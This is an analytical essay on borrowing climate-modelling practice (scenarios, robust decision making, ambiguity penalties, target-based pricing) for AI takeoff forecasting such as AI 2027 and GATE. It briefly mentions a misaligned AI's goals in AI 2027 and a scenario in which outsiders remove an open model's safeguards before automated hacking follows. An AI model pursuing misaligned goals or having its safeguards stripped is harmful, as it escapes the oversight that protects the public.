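In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios for advanced AI, which it said were modeled partly on the SSPs. Its staff listed 25 factors that might shape events and kept nine, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer gets a year ahead. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest, and revised the results using comments from 20 outside experts.

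The five scenarios are Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, and most have more than one ending. The think tank considered giving likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think through each possibility instead of asking which was most probable. The staff left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, and they say they did this for relevance, "not because it is unlikely". The selection therefore gives no basis for assigning each of the five a 20% chance.

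Each scenario also comes with numbers. The computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and the think tank slows this growth over time, most sharply in Plateau. Events in the stories also change the numbers. In Diplomacy, a major AI accident in 2028 holds back training, and in one ending of Arms Race, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan disrupts the supply of chips. GATE and the AI Futures Model have no equations for public fear or an invasion, so stories can add frictions that these models leave out.

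The scenarios are less independent of those models than they look. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson were on the expert panel, and the think tank took one of its upper limits on computing power from the *AI 2027* project. The International AI Safety Report 2026 also uses a set of OECD scenarios to present future AI progress.

### One story with a date in its title

*AI 2027* tells a single story, with a fork near the end, in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within about a year. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median for such AI when they began writing in early 2024. By the time they published in 2025, his median had moved to 2028, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years. They kept the date partly because moving the story by a year or two would have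 taken a lot of rewriting.

Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast of the exact year, and some were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median. At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2030, and his most likely year was 2028 or 2029. The median was later because the range of possible dates has a long tail on the late side. The year 2027 was close to his most likely year, but he gave only a 20% chance of human-level AI arriving by the end of it.

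Any story this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. The authors had to choose a misaligned AI's eventual goals, and Lifland thought their choice had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. Choosing the most probable event at every step doesn't solve the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likelier option will describe two uneventful years, although the chance of at least one extraordinary event in that time is 52%.

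The team wrote a second ending partly because they worried that a single one would make them look more certain than they were. But the story up to the fork still follows one path with one set of dates. Lifland had hoped others would respond with their own scenarios, and was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. By contrast, readers who find RCP8.5 in its set of four can at least compare it with the other three.

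### Borrowing the inputs and the shading

Takeoff modellers could use a common set of inputs in the way climate modellers use the SSPs. A takeoff model needs only the timing and size of a stall in chip supply as inputs, not its cause, so people who disagree about whether a treaty, an invasion or a recession is the most likely cause could share the same run. A comparison of takeoff models could use the Centre for Future Generations' growth rates for computing power as the first set of paths for its common-inputs run.

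However, a fixed path for computing power leaves out the feedback loop in which AI raises output and higher output pays for more chips. Climate researchers leave out a similar loop when they exclude climate damage from the SSPs, but that loop is weak, while the one in GATE drives the whole result. The shared path should therefore describe what companies would spend on computing power if AI did not raise output, and each model should add its own feedback. The gap between the shared path and each model's final path would show how strong that model's feedback is.

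Takeoff models could use the IPCC's two shadings, but they need the second one at both ends of the range. The IPCC needed it mainly at the top, because ice-sheet collapse could only raise sea level. Davidson's chart could keep its range of 0.8 to 12.5 years for the processes in the model. A second shading could mark a longer takeoff if companies run short of data or are slow to put new AIs to work, and a shorter one if capabilities jump suddenly, with the missing process written next to each end.

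### Whose probabilities?

If no probability comes with the scenarios, readers who have to decide something will use their own, whether or not they notice. The chance of passing 2°C this century is

$$P(E)=\sum_s P(s)\,P(E\mid s)$$

where $E$ is the event, $s$ runs over the scenarios, and $P(E\mid s)$ comes from the last column of the IPCC table above. The IPCC leaves $P(s)$ blank. Someone who treats the five scenarios as equally likely gets 59 to 68%. Someone who puts 40% on each of the two lowest and 20% on the middle one gets 19 to 35%, and someone who thinks of SSP5-8.5 as business as usual gets 100%. All of them can claim to be quoting the IPCC.

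When scenarios are published without probabilities, users still judge how likely they are. NZ SeaRise, New Zealand's sea-level programme, uses the IPCC's scenarios but calls the lowest one aspirational and advises against using it for adaptation planning. Here, people who know the subject are openly judging the scenario's likelihood. Banks that treated a pathway as a prediction also judged its likelihood, probably without knowing it.

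*AI 2027* is evidence against this case for publishing probabilities. It included them in supplements and beside the text, but many readers remembered the title instead. The first version of the same group's later model showed Lifland's forecasts on its front page, with his name beside the graphs, but journalists attributed them to the better-known Kokotajlo. Nobody in either field seems to have given the same scenarios to two groups of readers, one with probabilities and one without, and compared their conclusions, so the dispute remains open.

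Descriptive labels could avoid some of the confusion without assigning probabilities. Schmidt suggests that scenarios for "current policies", "current aspirations" and "possible backsliding" may now be more useful than a spread of futures without any climate policy. Such labels show how a scenario relates to the present, and readers can judge for themselves how likely it is. AI scenarios could likewise be labelled by their assumptions, such as companies keeping to their announced spending or governments enforcing a pause. The labels would need frequent revision, since the Centre for Future Generations found that even a month or two of AI news could substantially change the paths it had drawn.

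## Decision methods that do not need a trusted probability

Even a well-labelled scenario doesn't tell a government which policy to choose. The textbook method is to give each possible future a probability, use those probabilities to average each policy's results, and choose the policy with the best average. This method fails under deep uncertainty, when the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its inputs. Some climate analysts instead test each policy across thousands of possible futures, some rate a policy lower when models disagree about its value, and others set a goal and look for the cheapest way to reach it.

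### Looking for the futures in which a policy fails

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes of RAND, an American research organisation, set out a method they call robust decision making. The method is meant to find policies that do reasonably well in almost any future, even if they are the best choice in none.

The analysts begin with a list of policies and a list of things that policymakers can't control, such as economic growth. A simple model then simulates each policy in thousands of futures, each with a different combination of those things. For every run, the analysts calculate the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy on the list would have done in the same future:

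$$R(j,f)=\max_{j'}V(j',f)-V(j,f)$$

$V(j,f)$ is the result of policy $j$ in future $f$. If a policy has large regret in some futures, the analysts identify what those futures have in common, revise the policy and test it again. They stop when the regret is small in nearly every future, under every measure of success that the parties care about. Nobody has to estimate how likely each future is until the end.

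The statistician Leonard Savage had already described a simpler rule, which is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Lempert and colleagues point out that under this rule, the choice can depend on one far-fetched future. The rule also doesn't account for how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs. Lempert and colleagues therefore use regret to find a policy's weak points and leave the final choice to people.

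Their test case was sustainable development in general, and they used historical carbon dioxide emissions to gauge what was plausible. They asked how hard governments should push to reduce pollution per unit of output over the twenty-first century. They used a small model that divides the world into a rich North and a poor South, and judged the results by four measures of human welfare. The measures differ in whether they cover the whole world or only the rich countries, and in whether they include the environment.

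Each of the 16 policies on the first list would speed up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North, and by any of the same four amounts in the South. Every policy failed badly in at least one future. Adding one point in both regions did too little in futures where the economy grew faster than technology could cut its pollution. Adding two points in the North and four in the South worked in those futures, but wasted a lot of money in futures where the problem would largely have gone away without the policy.

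The one-point policy had passed an easier test. Lempert and colleagues ran it in three well-known scenarios from other researchers, ranging from social collapse to a peaceful turn to sustainability, and it did well on every measure in all three. An analyst who had only those scenarios would have recommended it. The three lie close together in the range of possible growth rates and rates of technical change, though their stories sound very different. The sets of four or five scenarios that climate and AI researchers publish can mislead policymakers in the same way.

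Since no fixed policy passed, Lempert and colleagues tried policies that respond to events. The best of these, called Safety Valve, sets ten-year milestones for pollution, adjusts the effort every year to reach them, and relaxes them if they become too expensive. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) recommend the same device for climate policy, to cut emissions without costing too much.

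To test Safety Valve, they sampled 5,000 combinations of inputs and discarded more than half because the population figures looked implausible. The policy's regret exceeded 2% in only 51 of the remaining 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, the South's economy grows by 6.2% a year while its pollution per unit of output rises, and cleaning up costs several times more than expected. Safety Valve limits the cleanup because of the cost, and the pollution causes epidemics that devastate the population.

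Only now do probabilities come in. Across the 51 bad futures, the best alternative on average was a policy that enforces its milestones whatever they cost. Lempert and colleagues calculated that someone should prefer it only if they think each of the bad futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. If $\varphi$ is that ratio, the total probability of the bad futures is

$$\frac{51\,\varphi}{2227+51\,\varphi}$$

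which is 2% when all futures are equally likely and 19% when $\varphi$ is 10. A minister therefore doesn't need to know the probability of the bad futures, only whether it is above or below about a fifth. One adviser who says 1% and another who says 10% can both support Safety Valve.

The 19% comes from a very simple model, and Lempert and colleagues say they aren't recommending an actual policy. But the procedure can replace an argument about the value of an unknown number with an easier one about whether it is above or below a threshold.

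### A penalty for disagreement

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg showed that many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, and stick to that preference even when someone explains that it violates standard decision theory. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, argue that it can be a reasonable attitude when the evidence is poor, and they built it into the evaluation of climate policy. They score a policy with what economists call the smooth ambiguity formula:

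$$V(a)=\sum_m p_m\,\phi\big(EU_m(a)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the policy and $m$ runs over the rival models. $EU_m(a)$ is the average welfare the policy produces if model $m$ is right, and $p_m$ is the weight on that model. The function $\phi$ rises with welfare but flattens as welfare grows. If $\phi$ were a straight line, the formula would give the ordinary average. Because it flattens, a bad result in one model lowers the score by more than an equally large good result in another model raises it. Of two policies with the same average, the one whose value differs less between models scores higher. This has the same effect as moving some weight from the optimistic models to the pessimistic ones.

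The formula still contains probabilities, the weights $p_m$, but the choice depends less on them. Millner and colleagues say this makes them a little uneasy. Someone who can't say how likely each model is to be right would need a second set of weights for the possible weights, then a third, and so on.

In their climate application, they collected 20 published estimates of climate sensitivity and weighted them equally. They then used DICE to compare a future without climate policy to one with emission cuts designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level. They expressed the benefit of the cuts as a permanent percentage increase in consumption.

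With the standard DICE damage function, the penalty hardly matters. The benefit is 0.63% with no ambiguity aversion and 0.76% with five times the aversion they consider representative. Under a stricter limit of 1.5 times the pre-industrial level, the benefit nearly triples, from 0.09% to 0.25%, but remains tiny. In the version of DICE they used, even 5°C of warming reduces output by only 6.5%, so the economy grows at almost the same rate whichever of the 20 estimates is right.

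They then replaced the damage function with Weitzman's, in which 5°C costs about 25%. The benefit of the same policy jumped to between roughly 20% and well over 100%, depending on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The penalty now mattered a great deal in most cases. The exception is a logarithmic scale of welfare, on which the penalty has no effect with either damage function. The penalty can only magnify differences that already exist between the models. If every model shares a damage function that assigns small losses to severe warming, the penalty changes little, even for a very cautious planner.

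Ambiguity aversion does not always favour stronger action either. If emission cuts do the least good in the models in which people end up poorest, more cuts would widen the gap between the good and bad models, and the penalty would favour cutting less. In one of Millner and colleagues' simple examples, more aversion leads to deeper cuts if the average benefit of cutting exceeds the cost, and to smaller cuts if it doesn't. They write that whether cuts do the most or the least good in the worst models is an empirical question. In their DICE runs, more aversion generally raised the value of the cuts.

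### Fixing the goal first

Target-based pricing does not use a damage function. A government chooses a temperature limit, and a model finds the cheapest emissions path that stays under it. The carbon price is the cost of avoiding the last tonne of emissions on that path. Since 2021, British officials have used carbon values calculated this way to decide whether a policy is worth its cost.

Critics object that using a target only moves the judgment about damage into the choice of the target. Nordhaus's method for making DICE meet a target supports this objection. According to Millner and colleagues, he set damage to zero below the limit and made it rise steeply to a very high level above it. A target is in effect a damage function that rises steeply at a limit someone has chosen.

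The position of the cliff strongly affects the price. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, gives the formula for the carbon price in DICE:

$$\text{price}=\frac{\theta_1\,\theta_2\,\mu^{\theta_2-1}}{\sigma}$$

$\mu$ is the share of emissions that society avoids, $\sigma$ is the emissions per unit of output, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ describe the cost of avoiding them. In DICE, $\theta_2$ is about 2.6, so avoiding half of all emissions costs a sixth as much as avoiding all of them. A target that requires avoiding all emissions in a given year therefore implies a carbon price three times as high as one that requires avoiding half.

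One reply is that the judgment is at least easier to see, because few voters will argue about a coefficient of 0.003467 but many can argue about 1.5 or 2°C. The price then depends mostly on the cost of technologies such as wind turbines and heat pumps, which people can observe today, rather than on the damage from warming that has never happened.

Another reply is that an explicit cost-benefit analysis can support the targets. *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset* (Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner, 2024) models emission cuts as insurance that people can buy against severe damage. The model allows for uncertainty about both the shape of the damage function and its coefficients, and adds a separate loss for tipping points. With a discount rate of 2% or less, it supports keeping warming below 2°C, even if emission cuts cost more than the IPCC estimates. Changing the assumed path of emissions without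 climate policy changed the carbon price in the model but not the best level of warming, which is a reason to set the temperature target first and then work out the price.

This second reply works only for people who accept the discount rate. Bauer and colleagues note that Barrage and Nordhaus prefer a rate of about 4.5%, and that the best policy in DICE allows warming well beyond both Paris Agreement limits. So the critics are right that a target contains a judgment about damage, and about discounting as well. Target-based pricing has the advantage of expressing that judgment as a single, visible number that a parliament can vote on.

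A takeoff model could work in the same way. For example, governments might require at least two years between an Automated Coder and superintelligence, and use the model to find the cheapest way to meet that requirement. This would suit GATE, which has no term for harm from AI. The method doesn't need an invented damage function, but the answer would still depend on the model's equation for how fast AI improves, which is also invented.

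### Three takeoff models and two policies

Takeoff models give dates and growth rates but leave out most policies a government might consider. To use regret or an ambiguity penalty, an analyst has to add a list of policies and a loss for each one. The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from a model.

Suppose three models disagree about how long superintelligence takes to arrive after the Automated Coder. It takes less than a year in the fast model, one to three years in the medium one, and more than three in the slow one. A government can prepare now, by paying for safety research and writing emergency rules, or wait for clearer evidence. The losses include the cost of preparing and the harm from being unprepared.

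| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Loss if the government prepares now | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Loss if it waits | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| Regret of preparing | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Regret of waiting | 0 | 0 | 60 |

For the ambiguity penalty, the example uses a version of the curve in Millner and colleagues' study, with aversion set to 1. The analyst squares each loss, averages the squares using the weights, and takes the square root.

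| Method | Prepare now | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 31 | 22 | Wait |
| Largest regret | 20 | 60 | Prepare |
| Loss with ambiguity penalty | 31.1 | 34.4 | Prepare |

The methods disagree because waiting does little harm in the two likelier models and is disastrous in the third. With an aversion below about 0.76, the government would wait, because the penalty would be too small to change the choice.

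As in Safety Valve, the analyst can look for the weight at which the choice changes. If the slow model stays twice as likely as the medium one, preparing has the lower expected loss once the weight on the fast model passes 22%. Lifland's December 2025 forecast gives the fast case 26% before his adjustment by hand and 30% after it, both above that threshold. With his full forecast in place of the table's weights, preparing still has the lower expected loss, at 33 against 35 before the adjustment and 33 against 40 after it. If the losses were right, the analyst could choose a policy without settling whether the adjustment was justified.

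Lempert and colleagues would look for policies beyond these two. For example, a government could take cheap steps now and pass a law that automatically triggers the rest when a warning sign appears, such as a sudden jump in the speed of AI research. Suppose its losses in the three models are 15, 22 and 55. This policy beats both of the others by every method, with an expected loss of 21 and a largest regret of 15. However, the government needs the trigger most in a fast takeoff, when it has to work within months. If it works too late, the loss in the fast model might be 105 instead of 55. The largest regret then rises to 65, and the policy becomes the worst of the three by that measure and under the penalty.

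The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau scenario can serve as a small test of such triggers. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives it two endings that share the same history until mid-2027. In one, a leading company's giant training run disappoints, and freely downloadable AI models keep prices low and access wide. In the other, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download. By December outsiders have removed its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows. Governments ban the publication of very large models in 2028, but nobody can take back the ones already released.

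A ban in 2026 would have large regret in the first ending, and no ban would have large regret in the second. A law with a trigger would do well in both, but only if it came into force within about four months of the successful training run. Two endings are enough to show that the trigger has to be fast, but far too few to show that the law would be safe. The policy that passed in three scenarios failed in a wider search.

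### Futures that nobody listed

All these methods consider only the futures that someone thought to include. In the example, adding a fourth column to the table of losses can reverse the answer. Suppose the rules bind only the companies that obey them, which lets a careless rival overtake the rest. The loss is then 130 if the government prepares and 60 if it waits, so preparing now has a regret of 70. That exceeds the largest regret of waiting, so the choice by regret switches to waiting. The choice under the ambiguity penalty also switches if this future gets a weight of only 2%, with the other weights scaled down. Expected loss still favours waiting, as it did before the column was added, despite the danger of a fast takeoff.

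Lempert and colleagues say their approach is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't diverse enough, and they would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters. This is good advice for a search for weak points, where an absurd future takes only some computer time and a moment of someone's attention. But anyone who simply picks the option with the smallest maximum regret should not follow it, because the most absurd future on the list may determine the choice.

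Deciding which futures are absurd is also a judgment. Lempert and colleagues dropped more than half of their sample because of the population figures. They acknowledge that people might dismiss Safety Valve's worst case as too perverse to take seriously, but add that perverse futures do occasionally happen.

The underlying model also limits the search. Millner and colleagues varied climate sensitivity and the damage function, but every run used the rest of DICE, and they call their assumption of no surprises a strong one. A policy that fails only when an ice sheet collapses will pass every test in a model without a tipping-point module. Drawing more futures from the same equations has the same weakness as drawing more parameter values in a Monte Carlo simulation.

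Lempert and colleagues tried to get around this by asking RAND experts from other fields to invent surprises that would make Safety Valve fail. The experts proposed a sudden leap in technology, a global epidemic, and a future generation that lives in virtual worlds and does not care about nature. To include these surprises, the analysts had to change the structure of the model, because no parameter settings would produce them. When they included the leap in technology, Safety Valve failed in 61 of 2,264 futures, slightly more often than before.

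Takeoff modellers could hold a similar contest for chip engineers, lawyers, diplomats and others who don't build models, with a prize for describing a plausible future in which a proposed AI policy fails. The prize need not be much larger than the $500 that the AI Futures Project paid its critic.

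## Differences between the two fields that weaken the analogy

A contest for surprises would work about as well for takeoff models as it did for RAND's models. Other differences between the two fields affect every practice described so far, and not all of them favour the climate modellers.

### Physics in one half of the model

The climate half of a climate-economy model has to obey the conservation of energy. Most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap goes into the ocean, which limits how fast the surface can warm. In 2013 Gerard Roe and Yoram Bauman pointed out that the time the planet needs to reach its final temperature rises with the square of climate sensitivity. If a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes 6°C of warming instead of 3°C, the planet takes about four times as long to get there. Some economic models ignored this and reached temperatures within two centuries that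 are physically impossible even after a thousand years. Researchers could find this error from the physics, without waiting to see how much the planet warmed. *Climate Change, the Economy, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, a chapter in a 2025 review for the US Department of Energy that is sceptical of strict climate policy, gives the error as a reason to distrust some very high estimates of the social cost of carbon.

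Modellers can also check the climate half of a climate-economy model against past data. Thermometer records go back 174 years, according to *Economic Damages from Climate Change to U.S. Populations* (Kopits, Kraynak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their harmonised study. Evidence of much older climates, combined with modern measurements, helps scientists estimate how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide. Economists can borrow the result. For its 2023 estimates, for example, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a small climate model that the IPCC also uses.

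Takeoff modellers have no such law. The heat limit in GATE caps computing power, but modellers can't use it to work out how much faster research goes when a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The group's rule of thumb is that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has lasted. METR's record of task lengths starts in 2019, so by this rule it supports forecasts into the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's simulations run into the 2050s and beyond.

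Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, which Davidson's model and GATE drew on for their method, shows how large an error can be. Cotra estimated spending and chip prices well, but assumed that algorithms improve by about 30% a year. The real figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander that a reader quotes under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year makes software 3.7 times as efficient, and 200% makes it 243 times as efficient. Her figure came mainly from one paper about an old image-recognition program, and later research found that measured progress varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. She had said that algorithmic progress was the input she was least sure of.

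The economic half of a climate model is hardly better grounded in evidence than a takeoff model, since nobody has observed an economy after 5°C of warming. But economists can accept the physics, assume a given amount of warming and argue only about the damage it would do. An error in the damage function also has a limited effect on the rest of the model, while an error in a takeoff model's guessed equation for research progress compounds.

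AI forecasters have some track record. Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has since 2001 put the chance of this happening by 2028 at 50%. Both reasoned from the computing power of the brain, and the AI Futures Project thinks this method has done surprisingly well. But Hans Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't arrived, so their success so far is that other forecasters have come to agree with them.

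### Which way the omissions push

Climate modellers can usually justify raising their damage estimates, because most of the effects they leave out are harmful. Kopits and colleagues call the existing estimates a partial accounting and expect wildfire smoke to be one of the costliest missing harms in the United States.

The most disputed exception is carbon dioxide's effect on plants, which grow faster when the air contains more of it. FUND includes a limited benefit from this, and DICE includes one only to the extent that its underlying damage studies did. The Energy Department chapter reports a version of FUND with a 30% larger benefit and a lower climate sensitivity. At a 2.5% discount rate, that version's median social cost of carbon for 2050 was under $19, with a 24% chance that emissions do more good than harm. Because the version makes both changes at once, this result doesn't isolate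 the effect of the larger plant benefit.

The chapter also cites a 2025 paper by the economist Ross McKitrick on the crop study behind part of the EPA's 2023 estimate. McKitrick found that half the carbon dioxide observations were missing from the study's data. When he recovered as many as he could, the projected crop losses became gains at every level of warming. If he is right, the EPA overestimated the damage to farming. This wouldn't reverse the overall direction of the omissions, because carbon dioxide's effect on plants doesn't reduce smoke, heat deaths or rising seas.

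Takeoff models leave out both factors that would slow growth and factors that would speed it up. Potlogea and Ho report that sceptics criticise GATE for omitting the slow spread of technology through the economy, the robots that manual work would need, and the market power of AI companies. Some AI researchers call the model far too conservative because it rules out an explosion driven by software alone. In GATE, software could improve that fast only if the whole economy grew by more than 1,000% a year. Expectations outside the model also differ widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, while others think growth could exceed 30% a year.

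A simple calculation shows why the direction matters. Suppose that a model omits $n$ processes, that each would change the result by an amount $d$, and that each independently has a probability $p$ of pushing it up. The expected correction and its standard deviation are

$$n\,d\,(2p-1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2d\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

Consider a model that omits nine processes, each of which would independently raise its estimate by $d$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lower it by $d$. With $p=0.9$, which is roughly the climate case, the expected correction is $7.2d$ with a standard deviation of $1.8d$, so a modeller who adds nothing is almost certainly too low. With $p=0.5$, the expected correction is zero and the standard deviation is $3d$, so the right response is to widen the range and keep the same median.

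Potlogea and Ho cite the criticism from both sides as one reason to take GATE's results seriously. This is weak support, because nobody has shown that the omitted factors that would slow growth are similar in size to those that would speed it up.

A modeller may still know which way to correct one stage of takeoff. Lifland moved the arrival of the Automated Coder later and made the takeoff after it faster, with separate reasons for each change. GATE's figure of 23% growth for 2027 is strong evidence that, in the early years, the omitted factors that would slow growth outweigh those that would speed it up. Neither case supports a single correction to the whole forecast.

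### Grading *AI 2027*

Climate economists will never learn whether their damage estimates for 2100 were right in time to improve them. AI forecasters can check many of theirs within a year. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group compared its scenario with events and found that its measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. Some of the results:

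| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Annual revenue rate of the leading AI company | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when that company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The score depends partly on judgment. Averaging over types of prediction gave 58 to 66%. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%, but the group preferred the lower figures because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. The grade for task length also depended on which prediction was used for comparison. Measured task length was growing slightly faster than in a typical run of the group's 2025 model that matched the scenario's dates, but at only 66% of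 the pace shown in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

The speedup of AI research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff, scored very badly, but nobody can observe it directly. One of the scenario's writers explained in a comment at Second Thoughts, an online publication, that the score was low mostly because the team had changed its mind about how large the speedup had been, not because of how fast it was growing. The team was therefore comparing one of its own guesses with another.

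By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since the group had dropped expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The scenario also had China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which apparently did not happen.

The group converts a pace into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. If the scenario puts an event $n$ months after its publication in April 2025 and events move at a fraction $r$ of the predicted pace, the event arrives after $n/r$ months. The scenario's takeoff runs through 2027, from about month 21 to month 32. At 65% of the predicted pace, these become months 32 and 49, so takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. When the group allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, takeoff moved to between mid-2028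 and mid-2030.

Fast checking hasn't made the forecast dates stable. The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model. Over the next eight months, Lifland's own forecast moved earlier by about two and a half years. The group says that improvements to its modeling changed its views more in 2025 than new evidence did. Slower growth in measured task length accounts for only 0.6 years of the five-year difference between the two models' median runs. A critic with no new data found several mistakes in the old model, so criticism was at least as useful as waiting for results.

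Takeoff modellers can get evidence about their forecasts quickly, an advantage that climate economists lack. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic came within three months of a forecast that such a speedup was very unlikely.

### Beyond the range of the data

The grading covers a period in which people still do most AI research. Stretching the whole scenario by the same factor assumes that progress after full automation will also run at 65% of the scenario's pace, and nothing that happened in 2025 tests that assumption. The stretched takeoff lasts about a year and a half, while Kokotajlo's median was about one year and Lifland's about two.

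Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI talent and computing power together determine how fast research goes, but that nobody knows what happens when there is far more talent than computing power. Progress might stall for lack of chips, or it might become extremely fast.

Two simple formulas show how little the early data can settle. Let $L$ be the factor by which AI multiplies research labour while computing power stays fixed. If extra labour can always partly replace chips, the speed of progress might be $L^{0.3}$. If it can't, the speed might be

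$$\frac{1}{0.3/L+0.7}$$

The 0.3 is illustrative, and both formulas give a speed of 1 when AI adds nothing.

| Research labour multiplied by | Labour can replace chips | Chips limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

When labour doubles, the two curves differ by about 5%, which is hard to detect when forecasters disagree about whether AI has sped up coding by 4% or by a factor of four. When labour increases a thousandfold, one curve is more than five times the other. Like the quadratic and Weitzman's damage function, the curves are close at low values and far apart at high ones, so an accurate forecast of 2025 would fit both.

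Kokotajlo reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed in the following year, and thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more at that stage than better parameter values. The group also doubted that even the data for the end of 2026 would make anyone highly confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

People can agree about the next benchmark results and still expect different futures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts Lifland with Mechanize, a start-up that expects different dates. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much each thinks benchmarks reveal about progress towards human-level AI.

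The measurements may also run out when forecasters most need them. METR must spend more to build longer tasks and to time people doing them. Kokotajlo worried that by 2027 METR would have more or less given up measuring, and that nobody could then tell steady growth in task length from growth about to become unlimited. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

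Early data are still good evidence about when the Automated Coder will arrive. For the period after that, experiments that give a team many more AI researchers but no more chips would help more than another year of benchmark scores, because they would produce data from further down the table.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of early takeoff might attract investment that brings takeoff forward, or cause enough alarm to delay it. Economic damage from climate change in 2100 also depends on how people respond to forecasts, but the climate responds slowly. AI companies can change their plans in months, well within the period a takeoff model covers.

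The forecasts clearly reach the public. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists mistaken reports about its revised dates, including a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Influence on investors and companies is harder to establish. Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world invests too little in AI, and AI investment is a quantity that their own model calculates. But companies competing for the same technology would spend heavily without any model. Showing that a forecast affected their spending would take an investor or executive who credited it with changing a plan.

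A forecast could delay AI milestones more by alarming governments than it could bring them forward by encouraging investors, unless the extra spending also sped up the research loop considerably. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and a forecast persuades investors to double spending on chips, every later milestone arrives about 3.6 months earlier. If the forecast instead persuades governments to halt large training runs for two years, the milestones could arrive up to two years later.

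Climate modellers avoid part of this problem by fixing the path of emissions, and the AI Futures Project now does so by assuming the fastest feasible progress. But if a company pauses training after an accident, that assumption no longer holds and nobody can score the predicted date, so some of the benefit of fast checking is lost. The group could recover much of it by rerunning the old model with the computing power and staff that companies actually had, and comparing the result with what happened.

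### Experts who work for the developers

Many AI experts work for the companies whose progress they are asked to predict. The AI Futures Project observes that people building the technology tend to expect it sooner, and that the most extreme dates, 2027 and 2028, come from Anthropic and OpenAI. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance that Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 comes true at about 6%.

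Companies also supply much of the data. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described a simple way to date the Automated Coder from how much AI speeds up programmers. The method assumes that the speedup minus one doubles at a constant rate until the speedup reaches about 20. The number of months until then is

$$D\,\log_2\frac{20-1}{U-1}$$

where $U$ is the present speedup and $D$ the doubling time, which Kokotajlo puts at five months. The result depends heavily on whose figure for $U$ one uses.

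| Present speedup | Source | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's measurements | 44 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |

Neither the low nor the high estimate is reliable. METR thinks its own figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join the study. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much the company's product helps them. Kokotajlo accepts this but argues that a constant bias would still leave a rapid upward trend. However, the survey figures behind that trend aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

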